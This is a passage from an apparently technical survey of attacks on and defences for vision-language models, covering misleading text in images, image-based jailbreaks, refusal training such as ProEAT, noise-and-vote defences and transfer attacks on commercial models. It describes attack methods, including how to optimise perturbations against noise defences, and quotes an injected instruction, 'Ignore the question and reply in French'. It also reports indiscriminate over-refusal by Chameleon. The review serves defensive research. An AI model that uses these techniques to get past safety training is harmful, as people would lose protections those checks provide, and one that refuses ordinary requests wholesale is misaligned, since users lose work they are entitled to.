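| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 96.1 | 72.4 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Trained on object questions | 97.9 | 98.7 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained on both | 98.1 | 98.7 | 84.1 | 85.1 |

Training on object questions alone made the models worse at reading, as switching off heads does in CLIP. Training on both kinds of question removed the conflict on this benchmark. Both cases used the same architecture and number of examples, so the difference comes from the mix of questions.

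The team also varied which part of the model they trained. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training only the vision encoder lowered accuracy on attacked object questions from 65.9% to 62.3%. Training only the language model raised it to 98.5%, while clean reading fell by only 1.4 points. The language model receives the question, so it can learn when a word in the image is relevant to it. This may also explain why editing the encoder helped large models so little in Liu and colleagues' tests.

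Some of the improvement may come from the model learning that the added word is always a wrong option. After training on both kinds of question, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99.4% with the hardest misleading words and 98.1% with no added word, although an attack shouldn't make the question easier. A model that has learned this pattern can rule out the most tempting wrong answer, but it might also reject a truthful label. The training and test attacks also use the same font and range of sizes, so the model could learn to recognise pasted text by its appearance, and handwritten notes would be a harder test.

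Lu and colleagues' method, QuISE, needs neither training nor access to the model's weights. It prompts the model to identify the words in the picture that could affect its answer, then replaces them with irrelevant words in two copies of the image, using different words in each. If both copies produce the same answer, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, the answer probably depended on the words, and QuISE keeps the answer to the original image.

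Across three sets of attacks, this method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 46.8% to 78.0%. It raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, from 72.7% to 85.8%. Qwen2.5-VL kept 80% of its score on clean reading questions, compared with 40% when the method used a single edited copy and no check for agreement. Losing one-fifth of the score is still serious for software that reads forms or road signs, and the method requires several extra model calls per question.

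An encoder that takes instructions could in principle avoid the conflict by design. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes one whose vectors can represent either the picture or the writing in it, depending on a text prompt. Telling it to ignore text made it more resistant to misleading labels written on ImageNet images. However, someone has to know in advance whether the writing matters, and the encoder still has to be trained to follow the prompt.

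### Edited networks and written instructions

Switching off heads has features of both families of defence. It changes the architecture, since the edited network has fewer working connections and its remaining weights are untouched. But Dyslexify chooses the heads by measuring accuracy on labelled, attacked images, so it fits the network to attacks much as training does, though it switches heads off instead of making gradient updates. Concept localisation is less like training because it needs no labels, though it still uses images with added text. Neither method is evidence that some designs resist typographic attacks on their own, because the text-reading heads are a product of CLIP's training and the unedited design is vulnerable.

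Defences against misleading labels may not protect against written instructions. If an apple is labelled "pear", weakening the text signal lets the model identify the apple by its appearance. But when a note reads "Ignore the question and reply in French", nothing else in the image contradicts it, so the language model may follow the instruction if enough of the text survives in the patch vectors to be read. Dyslexify does not change those vectors, and concept localisation's small gains on large models suggest that most of the text signal remains.

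RIO-Bench and the CLIP datasets test whether a model names the right object or reads the right word, not whether it obeys an instruction in the image. Training on both kinds of RIO-Bench question teaches a model to choose which words to use as evidence, but the training includes no examples of instructions. QuISE might detect an instruction, since it checks for any text that could affect the answer, but Lu and colleagues tested it only on misleading answers.

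Instructions written inside images matter most for software agents that browse the web or operate a computer, which *Reading Between the Pixels* identifies as a growing target. These agents have to read the screen to work, so developers can't protect them by removing their ability to read.

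## Refusing harmful requests carried by images and text

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests can still answer one for two reasons. It may misperceive the image because a perturbation has moved the visual tokens so far that the language model no longer responds as it would to the original. Or it may perceive the image and text correctly but answer anyway because its safety training didn't cover requests in that form.

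Comparing two rates helps to tell these failures apart. A model answers a share $s_0$ of harmful requests when the image is unperturbed, and a share $s_\delta$ when an attacker has optimised a perturbation. A perfectly robust encoder would give both images the same vectors, so it could lower $s_\delta$ only to $s_0$, and the harmful requests still answered would be failures to refuse. When Rando and colleagues attacked Chameleon, $s_0$ was 2.5% and $s_\delta$ was 47.5%, so nearly all the harm came from the altered images. LLaVA-1.5 often fails to refuse even without such a perturbation. *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it answered 36% of the harmful requests written inside images, which contained no faint perturbation for an encoder to resist.

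The two failures can be hard to tell apart. An encoder that can no longer read text will also stop a request written in an image, because the language model never receives it. This lowers $s_0$ without teaching the model to refuse.

A model needs accurate perception to refuse some harmful requests. In *CrossGuard*, Zhang, Li and Lu study harmless-looking pictures and text that express an unsafe intent only when combined. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of "disconnect the red wire", which is an ordinary instruction unless the equipment is high-voltage. A model has to recognise the equipment, connect it with the words and then decline. A robust encoder helps with the first step only if someone has tampered with the picture.

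### What robust encoders contribute

Hossain and Imteaj divide image jailbreaks into optimised perturbations and pictures generated or composed to carry harmful content. They aimed Sim-CLIP+, their extension of Sim-CLIP, at optimised perturbations because they reasoned that these depend on the same gradient steps as the attacks used to train the encoder.

Hossain and Imteaj tested the encoder against three jailbreaks. ImgJP produces an image that makes a model more likely to answer many different harmful requests. VisualAdv produces one that draws out abuse well beyond the examples used to create it. HADES moves the harmful content from the text into the picture. They report substantially better resistance to jailbreaks with little loss on clean images. But HADES also adds an optimised perturbation, and the encoder could be blocking only that, so an improvement against HADES wouldn't prove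 that the encoder helps with the harmful content itself.

Malik and colleagues tested their robust LLaVA models against an attacker who had the weights and paired perturbed images with harmful text prompts. The models produced substantially less toxic text than their less robust counterparts at every attack strength, although none had been trained against jailbreaks. The comparison of $s_\delta$ and $s_0$ predicts this result, because if the attacked image's visual tokens stay close to those of the clean image, the language model responds as it would have to the clean image.

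LLaVA's fallback is often to comply. Lu and colleagues applied FARE's method to the image encoders of three models and tested the models on JailBreakV-28K, a collection of jailbreaks not optimised against them. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The first pair of columns averages three kinds of text attack, the second pair covers requests written inside images, and the third pair covers generated pictures related to the request.

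| Model | Text, ordinary | Text, FARE | Written, ordinary | Written, FARE | Related picture, ordinary | Related picture, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53 | 53 | 36 | 34 | 32 | 25 |
| Bunny-4B | 25 | 27 | 42 | 38 | 15 | 14 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 51 | 48 | 32 | 4 | 31 | 13 |

The robust encoder made almost no difference in LLaVA and Bunny. The text attacks never pass through it, and the image attacks are legible pictures that it is supposed to represent faithfully. The LLaVA result also indicates that the model can still read a request in large print, although FARE makes it worse at reading. The tests on misleading labels had left this open.

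mPLUG-Owl2 is the exception, with success on written requests falling from 32% to 4%. Lu and colleagues don't test whether this model could still read after the training. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 65.0% to 58.4%, so a general loss of detail is at least as likely as better judgement about what to refuse.

### ProEAT: attacked images and attacked text in one loop

ProEAT, also known as E2AT, trains the model to refuse. Lu and colleagues took 520 harmful questions and paired them with unrelated ImageNet photographs. In each round of training, the method:

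1. perturbs the photograph, by at most 8/255, to make a harmful answer more likely;
2. searches for extra text that has the same effect when added to the question;
3. updates the connector and the language model to refuse the attacked pair, while also training them on ordinary conversations.

For an attacked image $x_a$ and attacked question $q_a$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log P_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x_a, q_a), \qquad L_{\text{clean}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x, q).$$

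The balance between them changes during training. ProEAT keeps a running average $m$ of each loss and gives the larger one more weight:

$$w_{\text{adv}} = \frac{m_{\text{adv}}}{m_{\text{adv}} + m_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad w_{\text{clean}} = 1 - w_{\text{adv}}.$$

If the running averages are 3 for refusals and 1 for ordinary conversation, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. As the model gets better at refusing, weight moves back to ordinary conversation. Upper and lower limits prevent either task from dominating training.

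Lu and colleagues add a third term that measures how far each loss exceeds a reference model's loss, intending it to guide the model towards consistent behaviour. If the reference model is frozen and the weights are treated as constants, the reference losses don't depend on the parameters being trained. The term as written would then enlarge every update by the same factor without changing its direction.

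Malik and colleagues found that adversarial instruction tuning fails when LLaVA keeps its ordinary CLIP encoder. ProEAT also keeps that encoder, but it works far better at its own task. The likely reason is that a model can refuse a harmful question about an irrelevant photograph using only the question, while captioning an attacked photograph requires it to recover content that the attack has damaged.

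Lu and colleagues compared ProEAT with three other defences on LLaVA. PAT adds a protective prefix to the text, BlueSuffix cleans up both the image and the text before the model receives them, and VLGuard fine-tunes the model on safe and unsafe pairs of images and questions. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Defence | Logic puzzles | Persuasion | Prompt templates | Written in image | Related picture | Average |
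|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 25 | 69 | 36 | 32 | 45.2 |
| PAT | 36 | 11 | 64 | 37 | 25 | 34.6 |
| BlueSuffix | 21 | 5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 20.2 |
| VLGuard | 5 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 |
| ProEAT | 0 | 1 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 5.4 |

ProEAT also lowered the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 0.2% on Bunny and from 43.4% to 6.8% on mPLUG-Owl2. It isn't clear how much of these large reductions comes from attacking the training inputs, because VLGuard doesn't attack them and still stops both kinds of image attack completely. ProEAT's lead over VLGuard comes entirely from text attacks, mostly the templates. On MM-SafetyBench, a second collection of harmful requests with related pictures, LLaVA's attack success rate fell from 29% to 1% with ProEAT and to 0% with VLGuard.

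The experiment lacks a control model trained to refuse the same 520 questions with unaltered photographs and text, so ordinary refusal training could account for much of the gain.

In the ablations on Bunny, after one pass through the data, training with attacked text alone left average attack success at 27%, no better than the untrained model. Training with attacked images alone lowered it to 7%, as did one combination of the two. Most of that improvement was against text attacks, which is hard to explain because both versions learned to refuse the same questions. In CLIP, by contrast, training on attacked images gave no protection against altered text. A version of Bunny trained with a longer text search reached 2% attack success, but its accuracy on ordinary questions, 48.6%, was the lowest of any configuration.

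The adaptive weights had little visible effect on safety. A version without them had an average attack success rate of 6%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 52.3%, compared with 54.7% for the most accurate version with them, so any benefit from the weights is in usefulness.

Small differences in these tables are unreliable. Lu and colleagues report three sets of results for what appears to be the same LLaVA model, each with an accuracy of 57.7%. Attacks that write the request in an image succeed 4%, 7% or 18% of the time, and those that use related pictures succeed 16%, 27% or 0% of the time. These discrepancies make it unsafe to rank training variants by a single image attack, but the fall in the average success rate from 45% to about 5–7% still holds.

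An earlier experiment in the same work trained only the connector. It pulled the connector's output for an attacked image $x_a$ towards its output for the clean image $x$:

$$L_{\text{connector}} = \|p(x_a) - p(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $p(x)$ is the connector's output after the encoder has processed $x$. Success on written requests fell from 36% to 4%, compared with 34% for FARE, and Lu and colleagues conclude that training the connector works better than training the encoder. The loss contains no refusals, however. It also has no fixed target of the kind FARE uses, so the connector can lower it by passing on less detail about every image. A connector that blurs writing would produce exactly this result. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 55% to 53%, but a reading test such as TextVQA would be the one to check.

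### The cost in usefulness, and what the attackers knew

Lu and colleagues measured usefulness on LLaVA-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions about images. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.7% for LLaVA, but fell from 65.0% to 61.5% for mPLUG-Owl2 and from 55.4% to 54.7% for Bunny.

The Bunny figure seems too favourable. A separate table shows that accuracy was 54.7% after the first pass through the training data, when 17% of written requests still succeeded. Attack success rates were near zero only after the second pass, when accuracy was 52.7%, and the third, when it was 51.3%. Near-complete protection therefore lowered accuracy by about three or four points.

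The wording of the refusals matters too. When every refusal in training used the same apology, LLaVA quickly learned to resist attacks, and no image attack in the test succeeded. But the model also began to answer legitimate questions with apologies, and accuracy fell to 50.5%. Varied refusals written by GPT-4 kept accuracy at 57.7%. LLaVA-Bench is a weak test for needless refusals, because few ordinary questions about pictures sound dangerous. A better test would use harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how to store a household poison safely.

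Most of the ProEAT results assume a black-box attacker who sends prepared jailbreaks and knows nothing of the defence. Lu and colleagues also ran what they call adaptive attacks on LLaVA, with 100 attempts for each of three methods. The success rate of BAP, which alters image and text together, fell from 68% to 2%. The rate for GCG, which searches for extra text, fell from 98% to 8%, and the rate for AutoDAN, which produces more readable prompts, fell from 100% to 8%.

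They state that the attacker was fully aware of the defence, but they describe no change to any of the three attacks that would exploit this knowledge. GCG also supplied ProEAT's training text. The results are good evidence that the protection extends beyond a fixed list of prompts, but weaker evidence that it would hold against an attacker who sets out to defeat ProEAT in particular.

*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* addresses that harder case, in which the attacker has the model's weights. It argues that safety training and external checks do poorly there, and introduces SafeMLLM, a second adversarial training method against jailbreaks.

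### Unified models and plain harmful requests

A unified model both understands and generates images, so it can do harm in more ways than LLaVA can. Peng and colleagues built Uni-SafeBench to test whether unified models are also less likely to refuse harmful requests. The benchmark contains 2,939 such requests across seven tasks. One task requires text alone, four combine an image with a question, one requires a new image, and one requires an edit to an existing image.

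An answer counts as safe only if it is harmless given what the user was trying to achieve and its content is harmless on its own. The first condition rules out plain instructions that serve a dangerous purpose, and the second rules out graphic content even when the request sounded innocent.

The published averages cover different numbers of tasks, because most models can't do all seven. The last column below therefore averages only the five tasks that every model can do, weighted by the number of requests in each.

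| Model | Generates images | Tasks | Safe, all its tasks (%) | Safe, shared tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | no | 5 | 92.6 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | no | 5 | 84.5 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-VL-Base | no | 5 | 61.6 | 62 |
| Chameleon | yes, but not tested | 5 | 99.3 | 99 |
| Show-o2 | yes | 6 | 68.9 | 69 |
| Janus-Pro | yes | 6 | 57.5 | 56 |
| Bagel | yes | 7 | 53.1 | 52 |
| JanusFlow | yes | 6 | 40.2 | 34 |
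| Emu3 | yes | 6 | 38.8 | 33 |

Using the same tasks for everyone makes the gap slightly wider, so the extra image tasks are not what drags the unified models down.

Chameleon explicitly refused 83% of the harmful requests, but it scored only 24.5% on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of ordinary image understanding on which Bagel scored 83.8%. Peng and colleagues attribute the low score to indiscriminate refusal, which makes Chameleon's 99.3% less impressive. Rando and colleagues' attacks also showed that the 99.3% does not mean Chameleon can withstand optimised images.

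Peng and colleagues conclude that current ways of unifying understanding and generation don't reliably preserve the safety training of the underlying language model. Their best evidence comes from harmful requests made only in text. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave safe answers to 98.1% of them. Three models built on it gave safe answers less often, at 89.4% for Show-o2, 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for Bagel.

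The researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to a refusal or similar safe opening as the first token of its answer. The average over 630 harmful prompts was 0.942 for the original Qwen model, 0.173 for Tar-7B and about 0.00002 for Bagel. The prompts contained no images, so misperception can't explain the low values for Tar-7B and Bagel. These are failures to refuse, which a robust image encoder would not fix.

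### Why the comparison doesn't isolate architecture

The three Qwen descendants are all unified models, yet their scores on text requests differ by 38 points, so something other than unification must produce that spread. Each team trained on different data with different objectives, and further training can weaken refusals even when the design stays the same. Qwen2.5-VL, which also builds on a Qwen2.5 model but doesn't generate images, kept its refusals and scored 98.7%.

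The DeepSeek models are better evidence of the effect of training, because DeepSeek-VL-Base and DeepSeek-VL-Chat share a design and a size, and neither generates images. The chat version had safety training and is 23 points safer, which is a large effect.

Peng and colleagues compare Janus-Pro with the chat version, which scored 97.8% on text requests to Janus-Pro's 63.5%. But Janus-Pro was built on the DeepSeek base model, so DeepSeek-VL-Base is the fairer comparison. It scored 64.8% on those requests, close to Janus-Pro's score. Across all five shared tasks, Janus-Pro trails DeepSeek-VL-Base by about six points and the chat version by 28. Most of the gap with the chat version therefore comes from safety training that Janus-Pro never had, rather than from unification.

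A second pattern in JanusFlow's results may stem from its architecture. The model was safe on 50.5% of inputs in which both image and text were harmful, but on only 19.3% of those in which only the image was harmful. Peng and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that harmful words trigger what remains of the model's safety training, while harmful pictures mostly don't.

However, the two scores come from different source collections, not from the same requests with the text swapped. JanusFlow scored 32.8% when only the text was harmful and 16.2% with no image at all, which suggests that harmful words alone are not enough to trigger caution. Qwen2.5-VL reverses the order, scoring 84.2% when both inputs are harmful and 89.7% when only the image is. The scoring method may also affect the results, because an accurate description of a gory picture can count as unsafe.

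Design does seem to matter in one case, requests for harmful images. None of the open unified models in the test ever explicitly refused one. Peng and colleagues point out that these models generate images through a separate pipeline, which makes refusing structurally difficult. Between 64% and 76% of the results were still safe, sometimes perhaps because the model couldn't draw what the user wanted. Bagel, one of the two open models that can also edit images, made safe edits in only 45% of cases and again never refused.

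The absolute scores probably overstate safety slightly. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the answers and agreed with human annotators about 94% of the time. When Peng and colleagues repeated the judging with a much larger model, the share of answers judged unsafe in context rose from 23.3% to 31.2%. They conclude that the small judge is unlikely to overestimate safety, but these figures suggest that it does.

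Uni-SafeBench measures $s_0$, the rate at which models comply with plain harmful requests. None of its inputs is an optimised attack, so it can't show whether a codebook or any other design feature would resist an attacker.

### Defences compared under one protocol

Teams that propose defences usually choose their own attacks, judges and baselines. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, put 13 attacks and 15 defences into one toolbox. Their judge scores each answer for harmfulness $H$ from 1 to 10, for how well it fulfils the request, $A$, from 1 to 5, and for detail $D$ from 1 to 5. An attack succeeds only if

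$$H \ge 3, \quad A \ge 3 \quad \text{and} \quad D \ge 3.$$

A vague answer to a dangerous question therefore counts as a failed attack, which makes the success rates lower than in most other work. Under this rule, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 15.5% of requests written in images, compared with 36% in the ProEAT tests, although the two sets of requests also differed.

Thirteen of the defences are filters and other additions that do not change the model itself. Jia and colleagues tested them on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against four attacks. One surrounds the request with distracting pictures, one writes it in the image, one disguises it so that the model has to decode it, and one splits it between image and text. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the defences.

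| Defence | What it does | Distracting | Written | Disguised | Split | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.0 | 9.7 | 56.6 | 12.9 | 25.5 |
| AdaShield | adds a safety prompt | 9.1 | 1.3 | 37.9 | 1.4 | 12.4 |
| ECSO | asks again using text only | 13.2 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 13.7 |
| JailGuard | compares answers to altered copies | 3.1 | 9.1 | 56.1 | 10.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | classifies the input | 21.6 | 9.4 | 55.7 | 1.3 | 22.0 |
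| QGuard | classifies the input | 18.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| ShieldLM | classifies the answer | 21.1 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 7.2 | 23.4 |
| MLLM-Protector | checks and rewrites the answer | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

No defence is best against every attack. JailGuard stops nearly all attacks that use distracting pictures but does nothing about disguised requests, while QGuard does the reverse. ShieldLM let through almost all the disguised requests that succeeded without it, although Jia and colleagues describe it as consistently effective.

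QGuard and MLLM-Protector have the lowest average attack success rates, but the comparison includes no scores for harmless requests. QGuard's 0.1% on disguised requests could mean that it decodes them, or that it rejects anything in such an odd format, including harmless puzzles.

The disguised requests also show that better perception can make a model less safe. They succeeded 56.6% of the time against GPT-4o, 54.7% against Google's Gemma 3 and 50.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 0.7% against LLaVA-1.5 and 0.3% against DeepSeek-VL2. The older LLaVA complied with 20.2% of the split requests, so it is hardly better at refusing and most likely can't decode the disguise. A model that can decode it also needs to refuse the decoded request, and some often do. The disguised requests succeeded 15.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 7.5% against Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025.

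The remaining two defences change the model or the way it writes its answers, and Jia and colleagues tested them on LLaVA-1.5. CoCa compares the model's word probabilities with and without a set of safety principles in the prompt, and shifts its choices in the safer direction. It lowered the attack success rate for split requests from 20.2% to 0.3%. VLGuard, which fine-tunes the model on safe and unsafe examples, lowered that rate to 1.2% and blocked every written request, as it had in the ProEAT tests. With VLGuard, the success rate for disguised requests rose slightly, from 0.7% to 1.1%. Jia and colleagues suspect that fixing one weakness created another, but both rates are too close to zero to support that.

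The toolbox includes no robust encoder or adversarially trained model, so this ranking doesn't cover ProEAT or FARE. VLGuard is the only defence that appears in both sets of tests. It is a demanding baseline because it blocks written requests without training on attacked inputs, and a defender who goes to the effort of adversarial training should expect to beat it.

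## How much results depend on the attack used for testing

A model's score under attack is an upper limit on its robustness, because testing can't rule out a better attack that would lower the score. Malik and colleagues tested the same LLaVA models at 8/255 with a single APGD attack and with APGD-Ensemble. The table gives average CIDEr scores for captions and percentage accuracy on VQAv2.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, single APGD | Captions, APGD-Ensemble | VQAv2, single APGD | VQAv2, APGD-Ensemble |
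|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5.1 | 1.1 | 26.3 | 0 |
| FARE | 39.0 | 13.0 | 35.7 | 19.1 |
| AdvXL-H | 54.7 | 32.9 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 64.1 | 41.6 | 45.3 | 37.6 |

FARE's caption score is two-thirds lower under the stronger APGD-Ensemble attack than under the single attack. On VQAv2, FARE and AdvXL-H are level under the single attack but 11 points apart under APGD-Ensemble. Someone who ran only the single attack would conclude that FARE's short fine-tuning protects question answering as well as AdvXL-H's far larger training, and that undefended CLIP still gets a quarter of the answers right.

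### What makes APGD-Ensemble stronger

Each photograph in COCO has five human captions, and a model's caption earns CIDEr credit for resembling any of them. A single APGD attack makes one of the five less likely. If that caption is "a man in a yellow shirt", the model may switch to "a person waiting for a bus", which could match another of the human captions.

Schlarmann and colleagues designed a sequence of attacks that closes this gap, and Malik and colleagues follow it. For captions, the tester:

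1. runs 100 steps of APGD against each of the five captions in turn, at half precision;
2. stops attacking an image once its score falls below 10 on COCO or 2 on Flickr30k, which is less than a tenth of LLaVA's normal score;
3. attacks the surviving images again at single precision, starting from the most damaging perturbation found so far.

The tester keeps the worst result for each image. If $A$ is the set of attacks and $\delta_a$ the perturbation that attack $a$ finds, the score for image $x$ is

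$$s_{\text{test}}(x) = \min_{a \in A} s(x+\delta_a).$$

Adding an attack to $A$ can lower this score but never raise it. The stopping rule reserves computation for the images that are hardest to break.

Half precision stores each number in 16 bits, so it keeps only about three significant digits and can round a very small gradient to zero. Single precision uses 32 bits. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports significantly stronger attacks on CLIP at single precision and uses it for every evaluation. Schlarmann and colleagues use it only for the last step because it takes more computation.

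Questions need a different version of the attack because ten people answered each one. An answer that $n$ of them gave scores $\min(n/3, 1)$, so three people are enough for full credit. An attack on "yellow" could make the model say "gold" and still leave it with a perfect score. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore attack each of the five most common answers until the score reaches zero. On most question sets they then add two targeted attacks, which try to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word". Almost nobody gives those answers, so the score drops to zero if either attack succeeds. Malik and colleagues don't mention this step in their summary of the procedure, but if they kept it, it would explain why ordinary CLIP fell from 26.3% to zero, since targeted attacks on it nearly always succeed.

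Weak tests can also make one undefended model look more robust than another. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' 2024 comparison of encoders scored COCO captions under three attacks at 8/255. CLIP and SigLIP tied at 94 under the one-step attack. Under PGD, SigLIP seemed clearly better, at 20.5 against 13.4, but under APGD the scores were only one point apart, at 7.3 and 6.3.

### Random noise at inference

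Some defences change the model's input while it is in use and leave its weights unchanged. They need little compute compared with adversarial training, but their results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. The simplest adds random noise to every image. In Malik and colleagues' tests, this made an undefended LLaVA perform about as well as robust models.

Random noise weakens an attack on ordinary CLIP because the attack depends on a precise combination of pixel changes, which the noise disturbs. A clean photograph has no such dependence, so the same noise moves its features only slightly. Malik and colleagues found that noise moved the features of attacked images much further than those of clean images, and moved them towards the clean features. As the noise increased, their average cosine similarity to the clean features rose from 0.53 to 0.71. In the adversarially trained LLaVA with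 a robust encoder, the similarity was already high, so noise could do little to improve it.

The noise has to be strong enough to protect the model. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) reports that noise of about the same size as a 4/255 attack gave CLIP no effective robustness, and that earlier work had used noise this weak as its baseline. This made more elaborate defences look better than they would have if compared with stronger noise. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) sets the noise level separately for each image. It measures how much further the image's features drift under strong noise than under weak noise, and applies a larger correction when the increase is large.

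An attacker who expects noise can search for a perturbation that works on average over many noisy copies:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(\theta; x+\delta+\eta, q, y)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the noise. In practice the attacker draws a few samples of $\eta$ at each step and averages the loss. The noise defence survived this method even when Malik and colleagues combined it with APGD-Ensemble, but they give no score for the fully adaptive attacker against whom it fails. Part of the apparent protection may come from the limited size of the search, because averaging over a few copies gives only a rough gradient and an attacker can always draw more.

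Many tests of similar defences assume a much weaker attacker. *FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that its defence raised CLIP's accuracy under attack by 52 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.1. The attack used ten steps at 1/255, and the attacker had the model's weights but did not know that the defence existed. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects CLIP's image vectors directly, includes the more relevant test of adaptive attacks and makes a more modest claim of "nontrivial robustness" against them.

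### SmoothGuard's noise and voting

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes nine noisy copies of an image and has the model answer the same question about each copy and the original. A small language model converts the ten answers into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into two groups. SmoothGuard discards the smaller group and returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger one.

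One test paired harmful requests with an image optimised in advance to make the model comply. On LLaVA-1.5, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 41% to 24%. The effect varied widely by subject, with the rate falling from 51% to 17% for fraud but only from 54% to 46% for sexual content. Qwen2.5-VL complied with just 3.5% of requests before the defence and 1.8% with it, so its results offer little evidence for or against the defence.

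Su and colleagues tested each model with one pre-made image and did not make a new one to counter the noise or the vote. SmoothGuard chooses the largest group of answers without checking whether they are harmful, so voting helps the defender only while the attack fails on most copies. If each of ten copies independently had a 30% chance of producing a harmful answer, six or more would do so about 5% of the time. With a 70% chance, that would rise to about 85%. An attacker could try to push the chance above one half by optimising the image over many noisy copies.

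The experiment also lacks two useful controls. Testing a single noisy copy would show how much the vote helps beyond the noise alone. Testing an ordinary photograph would show how often LLaVA complies without any attack, and therefore how far adding noise could reduce the remaining 24%.

In a separate test on some of the requests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut the success rate from 59% to 31%, and noise at 0.3 cut it to 26%. Stronger noise brought no consistent further gain, and Qwen's accuracy on clean images began to fall once the noise passed 0.3. The defence needs ten answers from the model for every question, which would be expensive in a busy service.

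### Reworded prompts

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried changing the text while leaving the attacked image alone. For captions, they told LLaVA that the image was or might be adversarially perturbed, or put a random string or sentence before the prompt. For VQAv2, another language model rephrased or lengthened the question. Mentioning a possible attack worked best, and random text helped captions about as much.

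One suggested explanation is that models attend more to their inputs when they struggle to relate them to each other. A simpler explanation is that the attacker had optimised the image for the original prompt, so any other prompt weakened the attack slightly. This would account for the effect of the random string, which contains no warning. If so, an attacker who knows the new prompt, or optimises over several, would remove much of the benefit.

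Those tests used one-step, PGD and single APGD attacks. Malik and colleagues repeated the captioning strategies under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255 and found only marginal gains for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. The same prompts gave additional gains in models with robust encoders, where the image features still kept enough information about the image for a better prompt to help.

### Attacks built on one model and used on another

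Attacks on commercial models usually rely on images optimised on public encoders, but testing a defence with such images can make it look much stronger than it is. Malik and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on FARE's vectors, and the resulting model scored 117.9 on clean COCO images. Images made to attack a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP at 8/255 lowered the score only to 114.1, while images made to attack the FARE model itself lowered it to 19.1.

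The same caution applies to the results in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, by Li, Yang and colleagues. They optimised adversarial images on a single CLIP encoder at 16/255, and GPT-4o scored how well each model's captions matched human ones, from 0 to 100. LLaVA-OneVision, which has no special defence, fell from 82.0 to 43.0. A LLaVA with FARE fell only from 68.5 to 62.6, and one with AdvXL-G from 68.6 to 66.9. Li and colleagues describe adversarial fine-tuning as relatively effective, which is true against attacks transferred from another encoder, but white-box attacks at 8/255, half the budget used here, do far more damage to both defended encoders.

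Li and colleagues also conclude that larger image encoders are more robust, because the InternVL3 models with a 6-billion-parameter encoder held up better than those with a 300-million-parameter one. But how well an attack transfers depends partly on how closely the target resembles the model used to build the attack. The larger encoder may have less in common with CLIP, and distinguishing between the two explanations would require a white-box test.

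Current commercial models remain easy to attack this way. In the same tests, caption scores fell from 84.5 to 42.1 for GPT-5, from 81.3 to 44.0 for Claude 4.5 and from 85.0 to 39.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer versions are still vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7.

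The most recent results come from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, the team altered 1,000 images by up to 16/255, each to make a model describe a different, chosen picture. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4o rated the model's descriptions of the altered image and the chosen picture as at least 0.5 similar on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a looser test than requiring an exact sentence. The table gives success rates in per cent for two earlier attacks and the team's own, IAU-FOA.

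| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5 | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3 | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6 | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 71.3 | 81.2 |

With MPCAttack, Claude Opus 5 seems nearly three times as easy to attack as GPT-5.6-Luna. With IAU-FOA, the difference is about a third. The models were the same in both tests, so much of the apparent robustness of the GPT-5.6 family came from attacks poorly suited to it.

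IAU-FOA matches groups of image patches as well as the whole-image vector, and optimises the perturbation over copies of the image with different brightness and colour balance. In a smaller test on six slightly older commercial models, removing the brightness and colour changes lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%. These changes probably also help the attack work on filtered images. JPEG compression lowered the success rate only to 80.3%, and rounding each colour to 16 levels lowered it to 77.8%. The best of the six filters, a learned one called DISCO, still left it at 58.7%. The attacker had not adapted to any of these filters, so the figures may understate the risk.

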